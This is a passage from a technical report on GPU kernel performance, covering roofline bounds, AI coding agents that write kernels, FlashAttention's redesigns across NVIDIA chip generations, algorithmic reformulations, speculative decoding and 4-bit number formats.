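A twofold or larger gap between the best kernels and the bound could mean that the agents missed something, or that no kernel can reach the bound. The hardware explains only a small part of a 2.5-fold gap. The measurements on Blackwell and Hopper chips described earlier suggest that even good code reaches only 80 to 85% of the advertised rates, so the best practical kernel would take about 1.2 times as long as the bound.

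The bound's assumptions probably matter more for some problems. SOLAR assumes that a kernel can fuse everything it is given, but a whole layer of a model can produce more intermediate data than the chip can hold, so the kernel has to write some of it to main memory. SOLAR can allow for limited on-chip memory, but not for the chip slowing down to save power or avoid overheating. In Amazon's results, whole layers had a mean score of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for mixture-of-experts operations, which route each word to a few subnetworks.

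Plain matrix multiplications and similar operations scored lowest, at 0.77. This may be partly because their baselines were already good, which left little room for improvement. If the best practical kernel takes 1.25 times as long as the bound, it scores only 0.67 when the baseline takes 1.5 times as long as the bound, but 0.97 when the baseline takes ten times as long as the bound.

But the search also missed available gains. NVIDIA's site ranks each problem separately, and Amazon led on 89 of the 209. Another team's kernel was ahead on the other 120, so the bound had not stopped Amazon's agents there. Some of those leads may be tiny. Other teams also overtook Amazon on whole boards in October and November, and Amazon regained first place on two of those boards by publishing more of its kernels.

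Kernels written by human experts can still be improved too. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary coding agents on 30 operations from Alibaba's inference clusters, weighted by the GPU time they use. The best agent reached only 10.7% of the roofline, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. The team then built an agent with profiler feedback, a library of optimization advice and a way to discard stale lines of search. In a case study, this agent raised a strong model's score from 28% to 42% of the roofline. The new kernels beat Alibaba's hand-tuned code on both attention operations.

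Agents seem to lack the right design more than anything else. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 tasks on a B200, with up to 350 turns for each. In one set of runs, the agents also received written guidance from experts, which explained the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques but included no code. For the three frontier models that solved every task both with and without the guidance, including GPT-6 Astra, guidance raised the average speedup from 1.69 to 2.49. The guided kernels were about 47% faster on the same chip, which is strong evidence that unaided agents fall short of what is possible.

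General advice helped much less than the guidance from Li and colleagues, which may have worked because it was specific to each task. When Qu and colleagues required their agents to read reference documents and a wiki, the final kernels were about 2% slower than those from agents that could ignore this material. The difference could be due to chance, and the agents required to read also lost some computing time to technical faults.

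One of their tasks comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. The PyTorch program transforms a 4096 by 11,008 matrix in five steps, each with two multiplications involving the full matrix, for ten in all. The expert design combines several steps using smaller 4096 by 4096 matrices, so it needs only four of the large multiplications. SOLAR counts the operations in the program it receives. Given the PyTorch program, it would count all ten large multiplications, so its bound would include work that the expert design avoids.

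## Can a different algorithm for the same result move the limit?

In tests by Li and colleagues, some Muon kernels ran faster than the bound computed from the PyTorch program because they did fewer large multiplications. Some scores came out above 1 and others below zero, so Li and colleagues did not report them. A time below the bound can therefore come from a better algorithm, as well as from the skipped work that Hari and colleagues use it to detect.

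An exact reformulation is a different algorithm that would give the same output if computers had unlimited precision. It can move the roofline limit by reducing the number of operations or the bytes transferred. On real chips, the two versions round differently, so engineers check that the outputs agree within a tolerance.

### Attention without the score matrix

Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others. For *n* tokens its inputs are three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*, each with *n* rows of *d* numbers. The computation has three steps:

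$$S = \frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}, \qquad O = PV$$

Each score in *S* measures how relevant one token is to another. The middle step, softmax, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and each row of the output is an average of the rows of *V* using those weights.

A standard implementation writes *S* to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes *P*, and reads that back for the last multiplication. With 8,192 tokens, *d* = 64 and 16-bit numbers, each input occupies 1 MB, but *S* and *P* occupy 134 MB each.

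Softmax makes it hard to remove those trips through fusion, because its denominator depends on every score in the row. Softmax also uses the row's largest score, which kernels subtract from the others so that the exponentials don't overflow. Just 128 rows of *S* take up 2 MB, eight times the shared memory of a B200's SM.

*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018) showed that a program can find the maximum and the sum in a single pass. The program keeps a running value of each and rescales the sum whenever it finds a new maximum. The idea came from a 1962 method for computing variance. On its own, it made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on a V100, an older NVIDIA chip. The paper notes that fusing softmax with the preceding layer would save another trip through memory but would be harder.

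Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, did this for attention. Their kernel works as follows:

1. Load a tile of rows from *K* and *V* into shared memory.
2. Load a tile of rows from *Q*, along with the running maximum *m*, running sum *ℓ* and partial output *o* for each row.
3. Compute the scores for this pair of tiles and update the three running values.
4. Write the running values back, discard the scores, and go on to the next tile of *Q*. After the last one, return to step 1 with the next tile of *K* and *V*.

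For one row of *Q*, with scores $s_j$ and rows $v_j$ of *V* in the current tile, the update is

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last tile, *o*/*ℓ* is the attention output. (The original kernel divides after every tile, which gives the same answer.)

Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 4, with matching values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile holds two scores and their values.

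| | Maximum | Sum | Partial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After tile 1 | 3 | 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 | 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35 |
| Tile 1 rescaled by e^(3−4) = 0.368 | 4 | 0.418 | 7.86 |
| After tile 2 | 4 | 0.418 + 0.135 + 1 = 1.553 | 7.86 + 0.135 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 51.92 |

The output is 51.92/1.553 = 33.43, exactly what an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives, though the kernel never needed more than two scores at once.

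For the 8,192-token example, the standard method moves 541 MB: four transfers of 134 MB, plus the inputs and output. With tiles of 256 rows, FlashAttention reads *K* and *V* once and makes 32 passes over *Q* and the partial output, moving about 103 MB in total. Both methods do about 17 billion operations in the two multiplications, so the intensity rises from 32 to 167 operations per byte. On a B200, this raises the roofline limit from about 250 to about 1,340 TFLOP/s.

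Dao and colleagues measured a similar effect on an A100 with 1,024 tokens, including the backward pass that training needs. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The amount of arithmetic rose by 13%, because the kernel recomputes the scores in the backward pass instead of storing them.

Tiling alone does not guarantee a faster kernel. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, had already computed attention without storing the whole score matrix. Their method cut memory overhead 59-fold for inference on 16,384 tokens, but the running time stayed within a few percent of the standard version. They aimed to reduce how much memory attention occupies, whereas Dao and colleagues reduced how often the kernel accesses main memory.

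SOLAR's bound already includes FlashAttention's saving because it assumes perfect fusion, counting only the inputs and output, about 4 MB here. It does not include savings in arithmetic.

### Doing less arithmetic

The simplest way to save work is to skip results known to be zero. In a model that predicts text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so half of the score matrix is empty. A kernel that skips the empty tiles avoids almost half the arithmetic.

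After that, little computation is left to skip. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) also skips the empty parts of tiles that straddle the diagonal. This removes 1/[2(*T* + 1)] of the remaining multiplications, where *T* is the number of tokens divided by 256. That is 10% for 1,024 tokens but only 1.5% for 8,192.

A related trick applies when a matrix product is symmetric, meaning that the entries above the diagonal mirror those below. The kernels in *Dion3* (2026) compute one triangle and copy it into the other, which saves about half the operations. However, *DMuon-2* (2026) reports that such kernels do not outperform NVIDIA's standard library for every matrix shape, so its software chooses between the two while running.

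Muon can use this trick together with the expert design. Each of Muon's five steps multiplies the large matrix by a small square one. Two steps in a row are the same as one multiplication by the product of the two squares, so the program can combine the small matrices first. The expert design replaces six large multiplications with nine extra small ones. It also rebuilds its small matrices from the large one partway through, to limit rounding errors. Counting only the multiplications for one 4096 by 11,008 matrix gives:

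| Version | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| PyTorch program | 4.4 |
| Computing one triangle of each symmetric product | 3.1 |
| Combining steps | 3.4 |
| Both | 2.1 |

This work is compute-bound, so both changes together roughly halve the shortest possible time on any chip.

Fast matrix multiplication is more promising because it works on ordinary matrices. Strassen's algorithm cuts each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Using the same method for each block multiplication saves another eighth of the multiplications each time. In theory, the algorithm needs fewer operations than the usual method once matrices are 16 wide. However, *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier CPU and GPU versions that became worthwhile only above a minimum width, which ranged from about 900 to 20,000.

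The extra data movement explains much of this. For two 4096-wide matrices on a B200, one round of Strassen saves an eighth of the 61-microsecond multiplication time, or about 8 microseconds. In its original form, it also requires 18 additions of 2048-wide blocks, which would take 57 microseconds in total if each one read its inputs from main memory and wrote its result back. The time saved grows with the cube of the width and the time spent on additions with its square, so this version would save time overall only above a width of about 30,000. Better versions fuse the additions with the multiplications or keep blocks in cache.

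Strassen's algorithm also loses accuracy. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) cites a proof that any method meeting a strict standard of numerical stability needs on the order of *n*³ operations. Strassen uses fewer, so it can't meet that standard, and in the paper's tests its error grew faster than the standard allows. This matters less for AI models, which tolerate a lot of rounding error, than for scientific computing, but it makes Strassen a poor replacement for a general library routine.

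### Checking several tokens at once

When a model writes text for one user, it reads all its weights to produce each token, and its intensity is close to 1. Speculative decoding raises the intensity by changing how the model generates text. As *Exstill* (2026) describes it, a small draft model proposes several tokens, one after another. The large model then checks them in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own.

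For the linear layer in NVIDIA's guide, processing five tokens at once instead of one raises arithmetic intensity from 1 to 5.0 FLOPs per byte and the roofline limit on a B200 from 8 to about 40 TFLOP/s.

The output keeps the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The large model accepts every "no" but only three in four "yes" proposals, so the output is "yes" 60% of the time. It replaces the rejected proposals, which are 20% of the total, with "no", bringing "no" to 40%. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated with the draft model to about 9,200 generated without it and found no detectable difference in their distribution.

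The speedup is roughly

$$\frac{\tau}{v + d}$$

where *τ* is the average number of tokens gained per check, *v* is the cost of a check and *d* is the time spent waiting for the draft, both measured in ordinary decoding steps. With 4.4 tokens per check, a check that costs one step and a draft that costs half a step, text appears 2.9 times as fast.

Drafting can use up most of the gain. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), a low-precision copy of a model drafted four tokens at a time for the full-precision version to check. Each check yielded 4.58 tokens on average, but reading the copy's weights added so much traffic that the total per token would fall by only about 15%.

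The roofline also limits the gain. An operator serving many users already processes many tokens per pass, and once the work is compute-bound, every rejected token wastes arithmetic the chip could have used elsewhere. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) measured intensity with hardware counters on an H100 and an H200 and found that the energy saving ends when the work becomes compute-bound. The number of tokens to draft also depends on the chip's balance of memory and arithmetic, so a setting tuned for one GPU may not suit the next.

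### Proved limits

Dao and colleagues proved only that no exact attention method can improve on the growth rate of FlashAttention's memory traffic for every size of on-chip memory. Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, proved a much stronger limit.

The idea is fairly simple. If on-chip memory holds *M* numbers, it has room for at most *M*/*d* rows of *Q* and *M*/*d* rows of *K*, which together yield *M*²/*d*² scores. Attention needs *n*² scores, so the kernel must refill the memory about *n*²*d*²/*M*² times, moving *M* numbers each time:

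$$\text{numbers moved} \gtrsim \frac{n^2d^2}{M^2} \times M = \frac{n^2d^2}{M}$$

FlashAttention's traffic grows at the same rate. The result holds when *M* is at least *d*², which it easily is on current GPUs. Saha and Ye showed that the result holds even with fast matrix multiplication. *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) reached the same conclusion for the backward pass.

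But the theorem holds only up to a constant factor. In the 8,192-token example, with enough on-chip memory for the 256-row tiles, its expression comes to about 8 MB, while FlashAttention moves 103 MB, so a several-fold saving could still be possible. The theorem also assumes two levels of memory, whereas a B200's L2 cache can serve some of the repeated reads. Adding on-chip memory lowers the limit.

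The theorem also covers only methods that compute the exact scores. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias, 2026) analyses a method that replaces the exponential with a polynomial, so it never forms the score matrix. With enough on-chip memory, the method's traffic grows only in proportion to *n*, as the size of the inputs does. But the method expands each row of *Q* and *K* into one entry for every term of the polynomial. For *d* = 64, a polynomial of degree 2 has 2,145 terms and one of degree 4 has 814,385, so the savings would appear only for extremely long texts. The method also works only if the input numbers stay small.

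Memory traffic may no longer be the main constraint. FlashAttention's successors for newer chips keep its basic algorithm and concentrate on keeping the Tensor Cores busy. Stashuk and colleagues removed the rescaling step from one version by subtracting a fixed number from every score instead of the running maximum. This change doesn't affect the result of an exact softmax, but the kernel has to guard against overflow, and theirs also approximates the exponential. In one profile on a B200, the Tensor Cores were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so that kernel could become only 3.7% faster unless its arithmetic were cut further.

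### Do agents find new algorithms?

Muon gives the clearest test. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a kernel that computed one triangle of each symmetric product but still updated the large matrix at every step. That kernel ran 7.2 times as fast as the baseline that Li and colleagues used. The model combined the steps only after it was given the experts' explanation, and its kernel then ran 11.9 times as fast as the baseline.

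GPT-6 Astra was stronger, and its unguided kernels were on average 15% faster than the experts' own code across all 26 tasks. Guidance made them another 24% faster. Most of that gain came from the advice about algorithms, so even this model seems to miss some of the experts' algorithmic ideas.

Agents can also get stuck on one design. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave an autonomous agent profiling tools, documentation and a record of past lessons, and asked it to match FlashAttention-3's speed on an H200. The agent reached half that speed in the first 35 of 133 steps, then made no further progress. Every later attempt was a small edit to the same design.

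A second agent, which received short questions and directions from a person, reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed. Each agent ran only once, and the second had a head start from earlier work. The second agent's largest gains came from moving some shapes off a slow fallback path and removing an unnecessary operation before each call, neither of which required a new way to compute attention.

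Agents do apply reformulations that people have already published. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) records an agent's work on a convolution, an operation common in image models. In the second round, the agent used a well-known method to turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication, and the running time fell from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. Two rounds later, the researchers wrote the next idea themselves and supplied a matrix multiplication kernel to build on.

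*Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) warns that success on common language-model operations may come from recalling published solutions. Recall can still be valuable. Milakov and Gimelshein suggested that softmax could be fused with the layer before it four years before FlashAttention was released. An agent that knew the literature and routinely tried such combinations might shorten such delays, even if it never invented an algorithm.

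## Does each new chip reopen the gap?

Attention also shows how a new chip affects existing kernels. Its basic algorithm has hardly changed since 2022, and engineers have tuned it for three generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Changes in how much of a chip's peak throughput attention reaches are therefore mostly due to the hardware or the code written for that hardware.

### One operation on three chips

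Tri Dao's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) divided the original FlashAttention kernel's work more evenly across the chip. On NVIDIA's A100 (2020), it ran about twice as fast as the original and reached 230 TFLOP/s, or 73% of peak. The same code reached 335 TFLOP/s on the H100, only about a third of that chip's peak. The H100 could do about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as the A100, but the kernel ran only 1.5 times as fast.

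Good kernels for plain matrix multiplication reached 80 to 85% of the H100's peak, so the chip was capable of more. But FlashAttention-2 didn't use the H100's new Tensor Core instructions or its TMA, the unit that copies data in the background. It also did little to run softmax and matrix multiplication at the same time.

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) used the new hardware and had two groups of threads take turns, so that one group computed its softmax while the Tensor Cores multiplied matrices for the other. In one test, taking turns raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to between 620 and 640. The July 2024 preprint reported a top speed of 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of peak, and the conference version later that year reported 840 TFLOP/s, or 85%.

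FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell chips do not support the H100's matrix instructions. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) is a redesign of the kernel for Blackwell that reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of peak.

### Where the bottleneck moved

From the H100 to the B200, peak 16-bit arithmetic rose from 1 to 2.25 PFLOP/s. Most of the increase came from the Tensor Cores in each SM, which went from 4,096 to 8,192 operations per clock cycle. But each SM still computes 16 exponentials and reads 128 bytes from shared memory per cycle. The unchanged exponential rate matters a lot for attention, because softmax needs one exponential for every score.

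Zadouri and colleagues work out how many cycles each part of an SM needs for one tile of scores. Suppose the tile covers *M* queries (rows of *Q*) and *N* keys (rows of *K*), each with *d* numbers. The two multiplications take 2*MNd* operations each, so

$$T_{\text{multiply}} = \frac{4MNd}{8192}, \qquad T_{\text{exp}} = \frac{MN}{16}, \qquad T_{\text{shared}} = \frac{3MNd}{8192}$$

With all three dimensions at 128, the multiplications take 1,024 cycles, the exponentials also take 1,024, and the shared-memory reads take 768.

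On an H100 the exponentials take the same 1,024 cycles, but the multiplications take 2,048, so a kernel could run the exponentials during the multiplications with 1,024 cycles to spare. On the B200 the multiplications also take 1,024 cycles, which leaves no spare time. If the two steps ran one after the other, the tile would take 2,048 cycles and the Tensor Cores could reach at most half their peak. Even with perfect overlap, any delay in the softmax holds up the Tensor Cores, and the softmax also has to find maxima, add up weights and convert number formats.

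The backward pass, used in training, has a different bottleneck, shared-memory traffic, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the five multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials. Without a design change, the backward pass could not exceed 77% of peak.

A roofline model based only on Tensor Core speed and main-memory bandwidth would miss both problems. For long texts, it would show attention as compute-bound on both chips and predict that the B200 runs it 2.25 times as fast.

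### Four remedies

Zadouri and colleagues relieve the exponential unit by computing some of the exponentials on the CUDA cores. A kernel can write any exponential as a power of two, and then split the power into a whole number and a fraction. For example, 2^(−1.5) is 2^(−2) times 2^(0.5). Computers store a number's power of two in a separate field, so multiplying by 2^(−2) only means changing that field. For a fraction *f* between 0 and 1, the kernel uses a polynomial:

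$$2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3$$

At *f* = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, while the true value is 1.4142. The polynomial takes only three multiply-and-add instructions. Its relative error is at most 0.009%, much less than the 0.39% that can arise when the kernel rounds the result to BF16.

The polynomial also needs extra registers, the small storage slots that hold each thread's working values. The kernel therefore uses it for only 10 to 25% of the scores and computes the rest on the exponential unit. At 25%, the unit's time per tile falls from 1,024 cycles to 768.

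The second remedy is to rescale less often. Earlier versions of FlashAttention rescale the partial output whenever a larger maximum appears. FlashAttention-4 keeps subtracting the old maximum unless the new one would change the scale by more than a factor of 256.

In the earlier example with scores of 1, 3, 2 and 4, the maximum rises from 3 to 4. That changes the scale by a factor of only 2.7, so the kernel would keep subtracting 3. The sum is then 4.221 and the partial output is 141.12. Dividing the output by the sum gives 33.43, the same answer as before, because skipping the rescaling makes both numbers larger by the same factor. When rescaling is necessary, a separate group of threads does it so that the softmax threads can continue.

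The third remedy uses tensor memory, a 256 KB store that Blackwell adds to each SM for the Tensor Cores' results. On the H100, these results occupy registers, which limits tile size and how much work can overlap. FlashAttention-4 keeps two tiles of 128 queries each in progress and computes the exponentials for one while the Tensor Cores multiply for the other. In the backward pass, it computes the current tile's softmax while running two matrix multiplications left over from the previous tile.

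The fourth remedy reduces shared-memory traffic in the backward pass by pairing thread blocks, which are groups of threads that run on one SM and share its memory. Blackwell lets two blocks cooperate on one multiplication, with each loading half of one input. The blocks have to exchange some intermediate results, but this adds less traffic than the shared loading saves. Stashuk and colleagues later cut the traffic again by storing partial sums for one of the outputs, the gradient of *Q*, in 16 bits instead of 32.

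| Backward pass, cycles per tile | Single blocks | Paired blocks | Paired blocks, 16-bit partial sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading inputs for multiplications | 2,048 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Storing gradients of the scores | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Exchange between blocks | 0 | 384 | 384 |
| Partial sums for the gradient of *Q* | 1,024 | 512 | 256 |
| **All shared-memory traffic** | **3,328** | **2,688** | **2,432** |
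| **Multiplications** | **2,560** | **2,560** | **2,560** |

Pairing the blocks brings the shared-memory time to within 5% of the multiplication time. With 16-bit partial sums, the shared-memory time falls below that, so the Tensor Cores become the bottleneck again.

### How much each redesign recovers

In the forward pass on the B200, FlashAttention-4 ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. It ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a simpler language whose compiler handles many hardware details. Zadouri's team worked with NVIDIA to add the techniques to cuDNN, and their blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, reports that the latest version of cuDNN performs about as well as their kernel.

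Later in 2026, Stashuk and colleagues beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% across 24 tests on a B200. The forward pass was 13% faster when every token could draw on every other, but 1.5% slower when tokens could draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. Their best result was 1,787 TFLOP/s, or 79% of peak. Some of the gain comes from giving up precision. In the worst case, the error in the gradient of *Q* was about six times that of FlashAttention-4, though it stayed within the tests' tolerance.

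The best results on each chip are as follows:

| Chip | Peak, TFLOP/s | Previous kernel | First redesign | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about half the redesign's speed | 230 (73%) | |
| H100 | 989 | 335 (34%) | 740 (75%) | 840 (85%) |
| B200 | 2,250 | does not run | 1,613 (71%) | 1,787 (79%) |

So far, each redesign for a new chip has brought attention back to between 71 and 85% of peak, with no clear upward trend. From the A100 to the B200, the best attention speed rose 7.8-fold while peak arithmetic speed rose 7.2-fold, so higher utilization added only about 8% beyond the hardware gain. But without the redesigns, much of that hardware gain would have gone unused, as it did when FlashAttention-2 first ran on the H100.

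Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so it had to level off. A perfect kernel on the B200 would be only 1.26 times as fast as the best one in the table.

These are the best results for each kernel, and other cases leave more room for improvement. In tests by Stashuk and colleagues, FlashAttention-4's forward pass reached 720 TFLOP/s, or 32% of the B200's peak, on texts of 1,024 tokens where each token attends only to earlier ones. With short texts, a kernel has less work to overlap with its delays.

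Here too, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On the H100, the final version of FlashAttention-3 was 2.5 times as fast as the code carried over from the A100. On the B200, the redesign was at most 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library in the forward pass. A user who waits for NVIDIA's library would get most of the new chip's speed, and kernel agents would have to beat that library to add anything.

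Some of the improvement also has little to do with the new chip. FlashAttention-4, written for Blackwell, starts the longest pieces of work first so that fewer SMs sit idle at the end. Zadouri and colleagues tried the same ordering on an H200, from the same generation as the H100, and gained 4 to 14%. Engineers could therefore have made this improvement on the older chips.

### Chips change unevenly

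Long-run trends suggest that imbalances between parts of a chip will keep appearing. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which covers chips from the mid-2000s through 2025, 16-bit arithmetic throughput doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of main memory doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, arithmetic throughput would grow 11-fold in five years and memory bandwidth 2.8-fold. The number of operations a kernel must perform per byte of memory traffic to be compute-bound would double about every two and a half years, so many compute-bound kernels would become memory-bound.

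In the newest chips, arithmetic no longer grows faster than memory bandwidth. The H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s and has 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, so its threshold is 295 operations per byte, compared with 281 for the B200 and a preliminary figure of about 182 for the next generation. The long-run growth rate for 16-bit arithmetic also includes the arrival of Tensor Cores in 2017, a jump that NVIDIA cannot repeat. The old rate is therefore not a reliable guide to how quickly arithmetic will outpace main memory in the future.

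Kernels may need retuning whichever way the balance between hardware components shifts. For attention, the bottleneck arose inside the SM, where the Tensor Cores outpaced the exponential units and shared memory. Main-memory statistics do not capture that imbalance.

NVIDIA has since fixed one of these imbalances in hardware. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes 32 exponentials per cycle in each SM, so a tile's exponentials take 512 cycles, half as long as its multiplications. The ratio is the same on the H100, and it makes speeding up exponentials in software less valuable. When Stashuk and colleagues tested their kernel on the GB300, which has the same faster units, its forward pass was within about 1% of FlashAttention-4's speed. The tests were not identical to those on the B200, but much of the 13% gain seems to depend on a weakness that NVIDIA removed within the same generation.

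Dettmers argues that chipmakers have run out of one-off features. His list of these features includes Tensor Cores and the TMA but not tensor memory or paired thread blocks. Neither of the last two raises a chip's peak performance, but FlashAttention-4 relies on both to approach that peak. Smaller features like these could keep creating kernel work even if Dettmers is right that there are no large ones left to add.

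### Amazon's and Google's chips

Redesigning a kernel can take a long time even on a well-documented chip. After NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's peak performance and another year to approach 85%, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *AccelOpt* (2025). Engineers working on other companies' accelerators have fewer examples to learn from. Companies with several kinds of chip have to repeat the work for each one, which is why Meta built the kernel agent described in *KernelEvolve* (2025).

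AccelOpt is a kernel agent for Amazon's Trainium chips. One language model reads a kernel's profile and plans a change, another writes the code, and a third records which changes helped or hurt. Each round, the agent makes 12 plans for each of six kernels and tries each plan twice, producing 144 new kernels. It receives no expert advice about the hardware.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 14 kernels from language models. Amazon's compiler had generated most of the starting code. They measured each kernel against a performance bound. Like the roofline, this bound is set by the slowest of main-memory traffic, matrix arithmetic and other arithmetic.

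| | Starting code | After 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium 1 | 49% of the bound | 61% |
| Trainium 2 | 45% | 59% |

This is similar to what happened with attention on GPUs. The starting code used slightly less of the newer chip than of the older one, and tuning brought both to about the same level. The differences are small, though, and 14 kernels is a small sample.

The search stalled on two kernels at about 82% and 83% of the bound, where little was left to gain. It stalled on a third because one dimension of the matrices was 64, half the width the chip's matrix unit handles at once, so the unit was hard to fill. On a kernel for Mamba, an alternative to attention, the agent reached 54.6% of the bound, slightly more than the 52.7% Amazon's experts reached in their own tutorial.

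The tuning was also cheap. With freely available models, the fees for all 14 kernels came to about $223, or $16 each. Sampling repeatedly from Claude Sonnet 4 gave similar results for about $5,800. If costs stay this low, a company could afford to retune its kernels whenever a new chip arrives, even for gains of 20 or 30%.

Google has a similar agent for its TPUs. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MaxKernel*, tested it on a TPU v6e using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 50 tasks came from *JAXBench* (Janapa Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which includes hand-optimized kernels with tuned tile sizes for eight operations from production models. On those eight, MaxKernel's code averaged 2.32 times the speed of code from XLA, the standard TPU compiler. The hand-optimized kernels averaged 2.02 times, so the agent's code was about 15% faster than the experts' code.

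That lead depends on two of the eight operations:

| Operation | Hand-optimized | MaxKernel |
|---|---|---|
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Megablox GMM (grouped matrix multiplication) | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 0.69 | 1.21 |
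| Plain matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |

On the other six, the agent's kernels were on average about 10% slower than the experts', mainly because the agent did so badly on ragged paged attention. Both averages treat any kernel slower than XLA's as matching XLA's speed. Plain matrix multiplication barely improved for anyone, which suggests the compiler already handles it well.

Without feedback from the hardware, Gemini produced correct kernels for only 10 of the 50 tasks, even with 100 independent attempts at each. With MaxKernel's cycle of compiling, testing and profiling, a typical run solved 48 and averaged 1.39 times XLA's speed. Taking the best of five runs raised these figures to all 50 tasks and 1.58 times XLA's speed. Wang and colleagues kept hand-tuned kernels out of the reference material the agent could search, though the model may have seen public ones during training.

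MaxKernel reports results from only one TPU generation and does not give them as shares of peak performance. The results show a lot of waste in compiled TPU code, but not whether a new TPU generation adds more.

Setting up an agent for a new chip may not take much expert work either. Hong (2026, *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs*) automatically generated a TPU agent from public documentation. The agent sped up production kernels, including FlashAttention, by up to 1.41 times. If the same approach works for other accelerators, a company could start retuning its kernels as soon as it has a new chip and its documentation.

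## How much kernel work do FP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4 create?

Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot do directly. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the 4-bit rate as four times the BF16 rate on the GB200, which combines B200 GPUs with a CPU, and six times on the newer GB300. But a 4-bit number has only 15 possible values. A kernel has to convert each 16-bit number to one of them without making the model much less accurate, and the conversion has to take less time than the faster arithmetic saves.

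### Four bits and a shared scale

A floating-point number has a sign bit *S*, exponent bits *E* that choose a power of two, and mantissa bits *M* that choose a position between that power and the next. With *m* mantissa bits, its value is

$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-\text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{2^m}\right)$$

The bias is a constant for each format. (When *E* is zero, the 1 disappears and the exponent rises by one, which makes room for zero and very small numbers.) Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) set out these layouts in the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, a standard that AMD, NVIDIA and five other companies wrote together:

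| Layout | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Smallest positive value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 0.000015 | 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 0.002 | 448 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

Eight bits cannot give both a wide range and good precision, so FP8 has a more precise layout, E4M3, and one with a wider range, E5M2. E2M1, the four-bit layout used by MXFP4 and NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

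Real models contain numbers far outside that range, so 4-bit formats use block scaling, which stores one scale factor for each small group of numbers. MXFP4 groups 32 numbers and gives them an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, so each number takes (32 × 4 + 8)/32 = 4.25 bits. NVFP4 groups 16 numbers and uses an E4M3 scale, which comes to 4.5 bits per number. NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor, because E4M3 scales cannot go above 448.

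If the largest value in an MXFP4 block is 10, the standard's rule takes the largest power of two that doesn't exceed 10, which is 8, and divides it by the largest power of two in E2M1, which is 4. The scale is therefore 2. Dividing 10 by 2 gives 5, which is halfway between the E2M1 values 4 and 6, which stand for 8 and 12 at this scale. The standard's tie-breaking rule picks 4, so 10 is represented as 8.

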